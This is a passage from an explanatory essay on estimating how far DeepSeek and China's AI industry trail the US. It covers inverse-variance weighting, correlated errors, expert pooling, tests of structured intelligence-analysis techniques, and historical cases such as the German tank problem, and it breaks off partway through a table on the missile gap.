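Liang's own figure for the lag behind the US is the hardest to interpret because reports differ on the range and on whom it describes. EFE applies the 12 to 18 months to DeepSeek. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives 6 to 18 months for China's whole AI industry. A Chinese digest of the meeting, 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), gives 12 to 18 months behind "the US". The calculation below uses 15 months for DeepSeek, though Liang may have meant something other than developer capability.

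### Inverse-variance weighting

An estimate's standard deviation is the typical size of its error, and its variance is the square of that. Inverse-variance weighting gives each estimate a weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance:

combined estimate = Σ(estimate / variance) / Σ(1 / variance)

combined standard deviation = 1 / √Σ(1 / variance)

An estimate with errors half as large as another's therefore gets four times the weight. If the errors are independent and average zero, these weights give the combined estimate the smallest expected squared error.

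Nobody has measured the errors of these three estimates, so the standard deviations in this table are invented.

| Evidence | Published figure | Comparable lag | Standard deviation (invented) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 8 months | 10 months | 2 months | 67% |
| Compute | A twentieth of rivals' compute | 7 months | 4 months | 17% |
| Developer's statement | 12–18 months | 15 months | 4 months | 17% |

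The compute estimate should have a large margin of error. Liang said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's 2024 research budget was enough to rent about 285,000 H100s, 14 times as many. If OpenAI's number has doubled every year since, the ratio in May 2026 was above 50, and the lag after distillation would be about 11 months instead of 7.

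The combined estimate is 10.3 months, with a standard deviation of 1.6. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 90% interval runs from 7.6 to 13.0 months, and the probability that DeepSeek was more than a year behind is about 15%.

Changing the invented numbers affects that probability more than it affects the central estimate. Weighting the three figures equally barely changes the estimate, to 10.7 months, but it raises the standard deviation to 2.0 months and the probability of a lag above a year to 25%.

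The analyst should also check whether the estimates disagree by more than their errors can explain. This involves dividing each estimate's distance from the combined estimate by that estimate's standard deviation, squaring the results, and adding them up. With three estimates, the total should be around 2, and here it is 2.1. A total of 8 would suggest that the figures still measured different things or that the analyst had set the errors too low. If the analyst found no difference in what the figures measured, doubling every standard deviation would bring the total back to 2. The combined estimate would stay the same, but its interval would be twice as wide. With only three estimates, this check can catch only large discrepancies.

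### Estimates that share their mistakes

The weighting formula assumes that errors are independent. If two estimates each have a standard deviation of 2 months and their errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 1.4 months, because one estimate is often too high when the other is too low. If 60% of each estimate's variance comes from a mistake they share, their errors have a correlation of 0.6 and the average has a standard deviation of 1.8 months, so the second estimate adds very little.

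For n equally good estimates with the same correlation between every pair:

standard deviation of the average = standard deviation of one × √((1 + (n − 1) × correlation) / n)

If each estimate has a standard error of 2 months, averaging ten independent estimates reduces the error to 0.6 months. If the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten reduces it only to 1.6 months, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it only to about 1.5. Averaging just two independent estimates would reduce it further, to 1.4 months.

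Estimates of the Chinese lag share mistakes for several reasons. CAISI and Artificial Analysis both use the public GPQA questions, so a developer that trains on similar questions can look better in both. Estimates of Chinese computing power that start from the same chip-sales data will share any errors in that data. Some estimates simply repeat another source's figure, such as the 13-month figure in ChinaTalk, which comes from IFP.

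Press reports are the easiest evidence to count twice. The Straits Times and Mint both reported in October that Chinese models were only 3% behind, but both were describing one note by Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence. The July stories about Liang's remarks also trace back to one source, a transcript of a single meeting. According to OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*, the meeting took place on 20 May, and DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic. Comparing accounts of the meeting can reveal a reporter's mistake, as with the difference between Li's range and EFE's, but it can't show whether Liang was right.

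In the DeepSeek example, the compute ratio comes from the same transcript as the statement. A correlation of 0.6 between those two estimates would raise the combined standard deviation only from 1.6 to 1.7, because the tests get most of the weight in the combination. If the transcript is fake, the analyst can drop the statement and use IFP's ratio of 16x for compute, which gives 6 months after distillation. The combined estimate then falls to about 9 months.

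The distillation adjustment could create a less obvious dependence. If an analyst chose its size to make the compute figure match the tests, they would be counting the tests twice. This concern applies only partly here because IFP's estimate rests partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

### Claims from interested parties

It is better to estimate a likelihood ratio for Liang's claim than to ignore it because he was speaking to investors while DeepSeek was raising money. The ratio is how many times more likely he would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false.

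The numbers in this table are also invented. In each row, the analyst starts with a 10% probability that the hypothesis is true.

| Hypothesis | What the company does | Chance if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has caught up with the frontier | Tells investors it has | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| It has caught up with the frontier | Makes no such claim | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 3% |
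| Its model is above a danger threshold | Tells a regulator it is below | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 6% |
| Its model is above a danger threshold | Admits it is above | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |

A company's boast to investors that it has caught up changes the estimate very little, because many companies would say so even if it were false. Silence is stronger evidence that a company hasn't caught up, because one that had would rarely fail to tell investors. Companies have an incentive to understate their capabilities to regulators, so a reassurance is weak evidence and an admission is strong evidence.

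Overclaiming is easy to find. Caruso (2026), in *Frontier Watch*, notes that Elon Musk kept roughly the same definition of artificial general intelligence while moving his predicted date for it from 2025 to 2026, as his company xAI raised billions. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank put superintelligence about ten years away in 2024 and about two years away by mid-2026, explaining that he had deliberately made the earlier figure too long. Son's case shows that we can't always tell from a speaker's interest which way he will shade a number. Caruso has an interest too, since he helped build a product that competes with such forecasts.

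Companies can also gain by looking weak. A leader may want rivals to relax, and a Chinese company may want to avoid American sanctions. Reuters reports that Washington has held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to a trade blacklist. DeepSeek therefore has some reason to understate its abilities in public, so its admission in April that V4 trailed by three to six months deserves slightly less weight. That motive is less likely to explain Liang's remarks, which were private.

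But he had another motive, because a company that wants money for chips gains from telling investors that it is behind for lack of them. His claim to have achieved comparable results with a twentieth of the compute also makes DeepSeek look good. His statement that DeepSeek trails is therefore more credible than his explanation of why.

Suppose there was a 50% chance that Liang would give a figure of a year or more if the lag really was that long, and a 20% chance if it was shorter. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5, which raises the probability of a lag above a year from 7%, based on tests and compute alone, to 16%. Inverse-variance weighting gave 15%. The results are close partly by luck, since both calculations use invented numbers, but also because both methods account for the same statement. An analyst who used both would therefore count the statement twice.

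### Does more information help?

Another source should narrow the uncertainty only as much as its new information justifies, but people tend to become more confident than that. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book written for CIA analysts, illustrates this mainly with a horse-racing experiment that the psychologist Paul Slovic reported in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*.

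Slovic's team gave a list of 88 facts about each horse and its past performances to eight experienced handicappers, who predict races for a living or for betting. Each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts he most wanted. The handicappers then ranked the top five horses in 40 real past races, with the names removed. They did this four times for each race, with more of their chosen facts each time, and stated how confident they were.

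*Additional information* (Collins) reports that horse handicappers given five facts per horse picked the winner 17% of the time and expected to be right 19% of the time. Chance would have given 10%, since each race had ten horses. Their accuracy was still 17% with ten facts and with 40, but their confidence rose to 24% and then to above 30%. An excerpt from the talk in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) adds that handicappers with more information were also less consistent, changing their rankings more often when they judged the same race again.

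The study had only eight handicappers. With more facts, three got worse, two got better and three stayed about the same. Each judged 40 races, for a total of 320 predictions at each level of information, so a real improvement of two or three percentage points could have gone unnoticed, but confidence rose by much more than that.

The design also understated how useful new evidence often is, because each handicapper started with the five facts he considered best. An outsider studying DeepSeek can't choose which facts to see first, and may see the most important one last.

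Heuer distinguishes information that improves an estimate from information that mostly raises analysts' confidence. More detail about something already in the analysis, such as another public benchmark score for V4 Pro, rarely improves an estimate. Additional factors such as job postings, the kind of information the handicappers received, usually don't either. Correcting a key number can improve an estimate a lot, as when METR found three finished models that Anthropic had not released. An estimate can also improve when analysts learn that they have misunderstood how the factors fit together, for example how much compute distillation saves.

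AI analysts are probably prone to the same overconfidence as handicappers. Heuer describes a study in which 32 psychologists answered questions about a person after reading each of four parts of a case file. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy hardly changed. AI analysts may do worse than handicappers, who were well calibrated when they had only five facts, because handicappers learn the result of every race, while analysts seldom find out whether their estimates of a company's unreleased capability were right.

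Heuer also cites experiments in which experts, including stock analysts, thought they were weighing many factors, though a few determined most of their judgements. Writing down the weights, as in the DeepSeek table, lets analysts see this. They can also record their interval before opening a new source. If the interval shrinks by a third after a fifth article about the same transcript, they can see that they have made a mistake.

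### Pooling the judgements of several experts

The signals are often different people's probability estimates. For example, five experts might put the probability that DeepSeek is more than a year behind at 1%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%.

| Pooling rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 24% |
| Median | 20% |
| Average of log odds | 15% |
| Average of log odds, multiplied by 1.5 | 7% |

The mean gives every expert the same influence, but a single high answer can pull it up. The median ignores how far outlying answers are from the rest, which protects against a careless or dishonest expert but also discards what a well-informed outlier knows.

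Another way to combine experts' probabilities is to average their log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and convert the result back to a probability. This gives small probabilities more influence than averaging the probabilities directly. On the log-odds scale, 1% is much further from 10% than 20% is from 30%, so an expert who says 1% pulls the combined probability down. This is sensible if she has strong evidence but harmful if she is overconfident. An answer of exactly 0% would force the combined probability to zero whatever the other experts said.

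The last row of the table pushes the pooled probability further towards 0 or 1, a step called extremizing:

pooled log odds = d × average log odds, with d greater than 1

Raising the odds of the average forecast to a power d makes sense when experts hold different evidence. Suppose three experts all start at 50%, and each then sees a separate, independent piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Each piece has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Someone who had seen all three would have odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. The average of the three answers is only 70%, and d must be 3, the number of experts, to raise it to 93%. If all three had read the same report, the right value of d would be 1, because 70% already reflects everything they know.

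The experts' starting point matters as well. Suppose the three started at 10%, and independent evidence moved each of them to 20%. All the evidence together would justify 56%. Extremizing with a d of 3 would instead give 1.5%, because the formula moves probabilities away from 50% and so lowers any that are below it. The analyst should move the estimate away from the probability the experts held before they saw their evidence.

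Extremizing helps when the experts have separate information, they are not already overconfident, and the analyst knows roughly what probability they started from. Past questions with known answers can help the analyst choose the extremizing factor, d. The next section describes experiments on pooling analysts' judgements. For the Chinese lag, d should probably be close to 1, since most experts read the same benchmark results and the same few reports on chips.

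### Frontier Watch

Frontier Watch is trying to pool experts' judgements of AI capability regularly. Its publisher, the public benefit corporation Q16 PBC, used *Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment of frontier AI capability* to recruit panellists for a first full cycle from 1 to 31 October 2026, and asked that none of them work for a laboratory under assessment.

Each Frontier Watch panellist scores the world's most capable AI separately, so that nobody copies a confident colleague. The scores cover reasoning, the pace of improvement, autonomy, AI's ability to improve itself, and infrastructure, with reasoning weighted most heavily. Frontier Watch combines these scores with measurements of capability into an index from 0 to 1, which represents the share of the distance to superintelligence already covered. It planned to publish only the median and the spread, after at least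 ten qualified people had responded.

Caruso acknowledges that the distance to superintelligence is a contestable idea and that the endpoint has no precise definition. The pool of experts was small in July, and he considers deciding who qualifies the biggest open problem. He also expects experts to be overconfident and to share assumptions. The project sells a paid version of its analysis, although he argues that this rewards accuracy rather than any particular date.

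Shared assumptions could greatly reduce the value of a panel this small. If ten panellists' errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average is worth about as much as the average of 1.6 independent judgements. The spread of their estimates would not reveal this, because people who make the same mistake agree with one another. Excluding laboratory staff removes one source of bias, but it also excludes the people who have seen unreleased models.

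The index can't be scored for calibration either, because a reading of 0.6 is not a probability and no event would show that it should have been 0.5. The index describes the frontier as a whole, so it gives no estimate of any one developer's lag. The same panel could also estimate the probability of dated events, such as CAISI finding a Chinese model level with GPT-5.5 by the end of June 2027. Frontier Watch could pool these probabilities by any of the rules above and later grade them with a Brier score.

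## Do structured analytic techniques make such estimates more accurate?

Intelligence agencies were combining conflicting signals long before anyone tracked AI developers. Many train analysts to do it with structured analytic techniques, which are fixed procedures in which an analyst writes out hypotheses, assumptions and evidence. CIA officers such as Richards Heuer and Jack Davis developed the techniques, and their use was largely optional until a 2004 law required American analysts to use them. The law followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which rested partly on an informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story.

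The agencies did little to find out whether they worked, as Artner, Girven and Bruce noted in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2017), a report for the research organisation RAND. The techniques target several common errors, and each could affect estimates about AI:

- Confirmation bias is reading evidence as support for what one already believes. An analyst who thinks Chinese laboratories only copy may treat every good Chinese score as proof of copying.
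- Anchoring is staying too close to the first figure one heard.
- Groupthink is agreeing with colleagues for the sake of agreement.
- Mirror imaging is assuming that rivals behave as one's own side would, for example that DeepSeek holds its best models back because OpenAI does.

Australia's APS Academy, which trains public servants, says structured analytic techniques give people a better chance of "mitigating (not eliminating)" such biases by making them think more slowly and systematically.

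### Four simpler techniques

In a key assumptions check, the analyst lists everything that has to be true for a conclusion to hold, then asks what supports each assumption and what would follow if it were wrong. For instance, the earlier estimate that DeepSeek trailed by about ten months assumed that distillation helps as much as having four times as many chips.

In devil's advocacy, one person has the job of arguing against the team's conclusion, whether or not they agree with it. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which this did not reliably make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in their original view.

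The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem, in which a team imagines that a year has passed and its estimate has turned out badly wrong. Each member then writes down why. This makes it acceptable to voice doubts members might otherwise keep to themselves.

An analyst using indicators lists in advance the events that would show one outcome is becoming more likely, then checks the list regularly. If the question is whether the loss of distillation is slowing Chinese laboratories, one indicator would be Chinese models falling behind in mathematics while keeping up in coding. Analysts usually draw indicators from past cases, so a list may miss a change that has no precedent.

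### Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is the best-known structured analytic technique and the one researchers have tested most. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer describes it as an eight-step procedure and a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

Suppose an analyst wants to know why a developer's model scores well on public tests and worse on held-out ones, as CAISI found with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The evidence in this example is invented.

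The first step is to list the hypotheses. They should exclude one another, so each of these is a claim about the main cause of the gap:

- Training on the tests: the developer trained the model on the public questions or close copies of them.
- Narrow skill: the model really is good at the subjects in the public tests, such as mathematics and software, but weaker at the subjects in the held-out ones.
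- Poor elicitation: the testers ran the held-out tests with a bad set-up.
- Biased suite: whoever chose the held-out tests picked tasks that suit rival models.

The analyst then lists the evidence (step two) and rates each item against every hypothesis (step three). In the table, CC means highly consistent, C consistent, 0 neutral, I inconsistent and II highly inconsistent.

| Evidence | Training on the tests | Narrow skill | Poor elicitation | Biased suite |
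|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model matches its rivals on public tests and trails them on held-out ones | C | C | C | C |
| Shown half of a public question, it often recites the rest word for word | CC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer's own prompts and a larger token budget hardly raise its held-out scores | C | C | II | C |
| A second laboratory finds the same gap with its own private tests | C | C | C | I |
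| It does well on newly written mathematics problems | I | C | C | C |
| It does well on new physics problems by the same writers | I | C | C | C |
| Inconsistency score | −2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Step four is to remove evidence that doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses. The gap itself fits all four, so the analyst removes it. The failure of better prompts counts only against poor elicitation, the second laboratory's result only against a biased suite, and the results on new problems only against training on the tests.

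In step five, the analyst adds up the inconsistencies, counting I as −1 and II as −2, and ignores every C and CC. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies, here narrow skill, ranks first.

In step six, the analyst checks how easily the result could change. If the new problems were too easy to be informative, training on the tests would also score 0 and tie for first place. The analyst then reports the conclusion along with the alternatives (step seven) and lists future observations that could change it (step eight). One useful observation would be the model's score on a private software test, because nothing in the table counts against narrow skill. If the model did well on public software tests but trailed its rivals on the private one, a difference in subjects could hardly explain the gap.

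### What the inconsistency score leaves out

Applying Bayes' rule to the same evidence requires a probability for each item under each hypothesis, instead of a rating. These numbers are invented too.

| | Training on the tests | Narrow skill | Poor elicitation | Biased suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 50% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Recites public questions | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Better set-up hardly helps | 80% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
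| Second laboratory finds the gap | 80% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Does well on new mathematics problems | 30% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Final probability | 84% | 14% | 1% | 1% |

The final row is the product of each column, rescaled to add up to 100%. Training on the tests moves from joint last place to a clear first. Its odds relative to narrow skill alone start at 2 to 1. The recited questions multiply those odds by 6 and the new mathematics problems halve them, so the final odds are 6 to 1.

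Most of the change comes from the recited questions. They are six times as likely if the developer trained on the tests, but ACH gives them no weight because they don't contradict any hypothesis. Even if all four hypotheses had started at 25%, the probability of training on the tests would have ended at 70%. Counting only inconsistencies also favours vague hypotheses such as narrow skill, which can fit almost any pattern of scores. Critics see the rule as a misuse of Karl Popper's philosophy of science, because a single test result can rarely refute a claim about one model in the way that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

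The priors account for the rise from 70% to 84%. ACH gives analysts no guidance on using priors, as Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*.

ACH also has no rule for overlapping evidence. The physics problems come from the same writers as the mathematics problems, so a model that does well on one set will probably do well on the other, whichever hypothesis is true. The second table therefore leaves out the physics problems. Counting them as separate evidence would lower the probability of training on the tests to 73%. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an experiment in which people using ACH tended to make this mistake, rating two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened the tendency.

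The example exaggerates these faults, and the two methods would often give the same answer. The likelihoods are also guesses, but the analyst can check which ones affect the conclusion. With equal priors, for instance, narrow skill would be the more probable explanation only if training on the tests made a model less than twice as likely to recite the questions.

Some agencies have moved closer to Bayes' rule. According to Dhami and colleagues, the British Defence Intelligence manual tells analysts to score how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores. If those scores were logarithms of the likelihoods, adding them would be equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, as in the second table.

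### A trial with fifty British analysts

Dhami and colleagues tested ACH on 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had worked as analysts for an average of 14 months. They randomly assigned 25 to learn ACH in a half-day session and then use it. The other 25 could work however they liked, and learned ACH afterwards.

Everyone read about an imaginary region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts learned how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe, and which of those traits a captured man had. They had to work out which tribe he came from. If the traits are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the second-largest tribe and a 31% chance that he belonged to the largest.

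| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered which evidence best separates the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |

Random guessing would have picked the right tribe 25% of the time. ACH made analysts more thorough, but analysts who used it chose the right tribe about as often as those who didn't, and were much less likely to use the population shares.

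The error figures come from a 2018 companion paper that used the same fifty analysts, so the two papers count as one experiment. The difference in error is weak evidence that ACH makes estimates less accurate, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. But the interval around the difference runs from 2 points better with ACH to 11 points worse, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely.

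The companion paper found one clear advantage of ACH, which was that analysts with it were much better at judging how useful each trait was. The correlation between their ratings and an objective measure was 0.68, compared with 0.17 for the other analysts. However, among analysts with ACH, those who rated the traits better did not give more accurate probabilities.

Only 5 of the 25 analysts taught ACH followed its scoring rule by relying on inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 added up the evidence for and against each tribe. The rule may waste what analysts have learned about the evidence, but because so few followed it, this would explain at most part of the result. The trial therefore measures the effect of teaching ACH, which may differ from the effect of using it perfectly.

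### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

MITRE's *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* reports an experiment with only 24 participants, who judged new evidence partly by what they already believed. ACH reduced this bias in people with no experience of analysis, but not in experienced analysts, who showed less of it to begin with.

Karvetski and Mandel cite a later experiment by Martha Whitesmith, who tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff. She based the task on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons. ACH made no statistically significant difference to the share of participants who showed confirmation bias or the share who were influenced by the order of the evidence. Her groups were fairly small, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

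Analysts may also need less protection from this bias than Heuer thought. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets four short problems, designed so that the answers would show what kind of evidence each person used.

| Evidence used | Share of participants | Share of these who responded to changes in credibility |
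|---|---|---|
| For and against each hypothesis | 66% | 98% |
| Only supporting evidence | 19% | 73% |
| Only contradicting evidence, as ACH recommends | 15% | 33% |

The last row covers only nine people. Still, it gives no reason to teach analysts to ignore supporting evidence.

In the same paper, 161 staff and students at a British university saw the evidence either as text or in one of two tables. One table used the ACH layout, with evidence in rows and hypotheses in columns, and the other swapped them. People who saw the swapped table relied on supporting evidence alone less often than those who saw the ACH-style table. The experiment tested only the layout, but it suggests that the tables above might work better with their rows and columns swapped.

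Two larger experiments also found no benefit from ACH. In one, described in the 2024 paper, 191 law students assessed a criminal suspect. Those trained in ACH rated the likelihood of guilt about the same as the others did, and only around a third of those trained reported using the matrix.

In the other, Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases with vague evidence from sources of varying reliability. The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether each person's probabilities were consistent with one another and with that person's own reading of the evidence. ACH gave no advantage, and people using it tended to give weight to evidence that favoured neither hypothesis.

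Choosing team members with different views may help more. In *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008), student groups all used a shared version of ACH, and confirmation bias was weaker in groups whose members started with different views.

### Why the reviews disagree

*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* (Coulthart, 2015) evaluated 12 structured techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, and found moderate to strong evidence for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), brainstorming and devil's advocacy. But weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and a small experiment with 21 graduate students had a similar result. This supports the part of ACH that makes people examine each piece of evidence, but not the way it adds up the results.

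Most of the experiments described above came later, so the later review, Wilcox and Mandel's *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), is the better guide to accuracy. They found six experiments on ACH, reported in seven articles, and concluded that it has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, though parts of it might help. They discourage agencies from making it compulsory. Mandel had worked on three of the experiments, so he was partly reviewing his own results, but the other three, by MITRE, by Whitesmith and with the law students, don't make a much better case for ACH.

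Artner and colleagues examined a sample of 63 real intelligence papers, 18 of which showed signs of a structured technique. In those 18, analysts generally considered a wider range of outcomes than in the rest, where they mostly assumed that current trends would continue. The comparison can't show that the techniques caused the difference, because analysts had chosen when to use them. The researchers also didn't check whether the papers' conclusions turned out to be right.

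### Transparency and realism

Defenders say the techniques have purposes besides accuracy. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that their value lies in showing a commander the assumptions, indicators and rejected hypotheses behind an estimate, so that the commander can judge how far to trust it. Heuer likewise recommended ACH for controversial questions on which analysts want to leave an audit trail.

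Estimates of AI capability would benefit from more visible reasoning. A reader of the ACH table can dispute a single rating, such as whether the new mathematics problems really count against the hypothesis of training on the tests, which isn't possible when the estimate is only "about six months".

But an audit trail is useful only if the conclusion follows from it. In the fifty-analyst trial, 9 of the 25 analysts with ACH reached a conclusion that didn't match their own revised table, and only one of the 25 applied the rating scale consistently. The researchers could check the working of 16 analysts without ACH, and all 16 reached conclusions that matched their working.

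Defenders also object that short laboratory tasks leave out most of what makes real analysis hard, such as missing evidence and deliberate deception. Dhami and colleagues reply that ACH should work better on neat problems than on messy ones, so they see no reason to expect more from it in practice. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter of Whitesmith's book, gives them some support, because it reports no compelling evidence that confirmation bias affects intelligence analysis differently from other kinds of analysis.

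The objection still has some force, because the tribes problem supplied every hypothesis and all the evidence. A method that makes people look for missing hypotheses can't help much when none are missing. In the worked example, an analyst who never thought of poor elicitation would not have asked to rerun the test with better prompts. There is little evidence on whether such methods help people think of more hypotheses. In a study of 27 junior engineers that Dhami and colleagues describe, people using ACH did not consistently produce more hypotheses than people using two other techniques.

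### Correcting and pooling the probabilities

The companion paper also tested two ways to improve the probabilities after the analysts had given them. The four tribes covered every possibility, so each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 100%. On average, they added up to 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

The simplest correction is to divide each probability by the total. If an analyst gives the four hypotheses 60%, 45%, 30% and 15%, the total is 150%, and the corrected figures are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Dividing by the total reduced the average error across all fifty analysts from 23 points to 13. The researchers' main method, a different correction, reduced it to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all fifty analysts then reduced the error to 9 points, 61% less than at the start. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts.

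These improvements are less impressive than they sound. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of 13.5 points, and correction only brought the typical analyst to about that level. Someone who copied the population shares from the question would have put the wrong tribe first, but their error would have been 9.5 points, almost as low as all fifty analysts combined. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because it pulls the answers towards 25% each. But larger groups of analysts were better at ranking the tribes from most to least likely, and averaging random numbers gave no such improvement, so the analysts' answers did contain some real information that pooling brought out.

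For estimates of what AI developers can do, this evidence supports keeping ACH's table but replacing its score. The table helps analysts list the evidence and see which items distinguish between the hypotheses. They can then fill it with likelihoods instead of consistency ratings, start from explicit priors, and make sure the final probabilities add up to 100%. Two or three colleagues should do this separately before averaging their results. The priors will probably be hardest to set. In the worked example, a good prior would come from how often past gaps between public and held-out scores turned out to result from training on the tests, but developers have little reason to admit to such training.

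## How accurate have intelligence estimates of rivals' capabilities been?

Historical cases where the truth later came out can show how well analysts judge a real rival that is trying to hide something, which experiments with imaginary tribes can't. Four of the best known are German tank production in the Second World War, the first Soviet atomic bomb, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, and Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002.

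### German tank production

Early in World War II, the Allies estimated German output by extrapolating from prewar production or by working out how much equipment the German army's known units would need. Spies and prisoners supplied more figures, but these contradicted one another. According to *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947), analysts could find a report to support any figure for a given factory, so they fell back on what seemed reasonable.

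In early 1943, the American embassy in London began studying the markings on captured equipment. German factories put serial numbers on parts to trace defects and manage spares. If the numbers run from 1 without gaps, a random sample shows roughly how many items exist.

Suppose the Allies capture k tanks, and the highest serial number among them is m. The total is at least m and probably more, because the newest tank is unlikely to be among those captured. Below m there are k gaps, counting the one below the smallest captured number, and together they hold m − k unseen numbers. The average gap is therefore

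(m − k) / k = m/k − 1

If the Allies are equally likely to capture any tank, the gap above m should be about as large as the others, on average. Adding it to m gives

estimated total = m + m/k − 1

For example, if the captured tanks are numbered 14, 37, 58, 92 and 120, the gaps below them contain 13, 22, 20, 33 and 27 unseen numbers. The average gap is 23, so the estimate is 120 + 23 = 143.

This formula is right on average. If the true total is N, the N − k unseen numbers fall into k + 1 gaps of equal average size, including the one above m. That gap averages (N − k)/(k + 1), so m averages k(N + 1)/(k + 1). Putting that value into the formula gives N. The statistician Leo Goodman showed that no other unbiased formula has a smaller variance, as Simon (2023) notes in *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem*.

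A single estimate can still be far from the true number. If more than about 217 tanks existed, five randomly captured tanks would all be numbered 120 or lower less than 5% of the time, so a 95% interval runs from 120 to about 217. With twenty captures and the same highest number, the estimate would be 125 and the interval would run from 120 to about 138.

The analysts had about 1,200 chassis numbers, mostly from captured documents such as log books and repair records. The numbering had gaps because each new model started at a fresh block of 100, which left unused numbers at the end of the previous block. The analysts estimated how many numbers were unused by checking how rarely the high numbers in each block turned up. They also used gearbox numbers, which ran without breaks.

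| Month | Conventional estimate | Serial-number estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

The conventional estimates of monthly production were four and a half to eight times the actual figures. The serial-number estimates were 39% too high in the first month and 10% and 4% too low in the other two.

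The comparison is somewhat unfair to the conventional analysts, whose figures come from a document of August 1942. The serial-number analysts started work in 1943 and could look back at those months using captured records. Ruggles had also worked on the project.

A fairer test came shortly before the Normandy landings, when the army wanted to know how many of the new Panther tanks it would face. The analysts had two captured Panthers, whose rubber wheel tyres were marked with the number of the mould that had shaped them. Among about 20 tyres from one maker, the highest mould number was 77, so the formula gives 77 + 77/20 − 1, or about 80 moulds. British manufacturers told the analysts how many tyres a mould could produce. The analysts then estimated that Germany was making 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, and German records later showed 276. They had assumed that the tyre makers were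 working at full capacity, so the close match was partly luck.

The method also failed at times. Estimates of assault guns were 71% too low for 1942 because the people collecting markings had neglected these vehicles. The analysts also estimated that Germany had built 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944, but the true number was probably no more than 6,000. They had counted components correctly, but a shortage of sheet metal kept the factories from assembling them. An analyst who counts a developer's chips can likewise overestimate its models if the developer lacks something else it needs to build them.

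### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In July 1949, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) repeated the same dates in a memorandum of 20 September, more than two weeks after an American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the test.

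The agencies knew that the Soviet Union was mining uranium in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, had recruited German scientists, and was buying materials used to make uranium metal. They knew little about its reactors or how far its bomb design had progressed. They therefore based their estimate of the date largely on how much uranium ore they thought the Soviets could get and how long each step should take.

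Both assumptions led to underestimates of Soviet progress. The Soviet Union found more ore than the Americans expected, and spies, notably the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given it the design of the American plutonium bomb, which its first bomb closely copied. An estimate of Chinese AI capabilities based only on domestic chips, without accounting for distillation, would also be too low.

The agencies' central date was almost four years late, but their "earliest possible" date was the more serious error. By calling it that, they claimed to be nearly certain that there would be no bomb before then, and the bomb came at least ten months earlier.

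### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American agencies then tried to estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would have.

| Date of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
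|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
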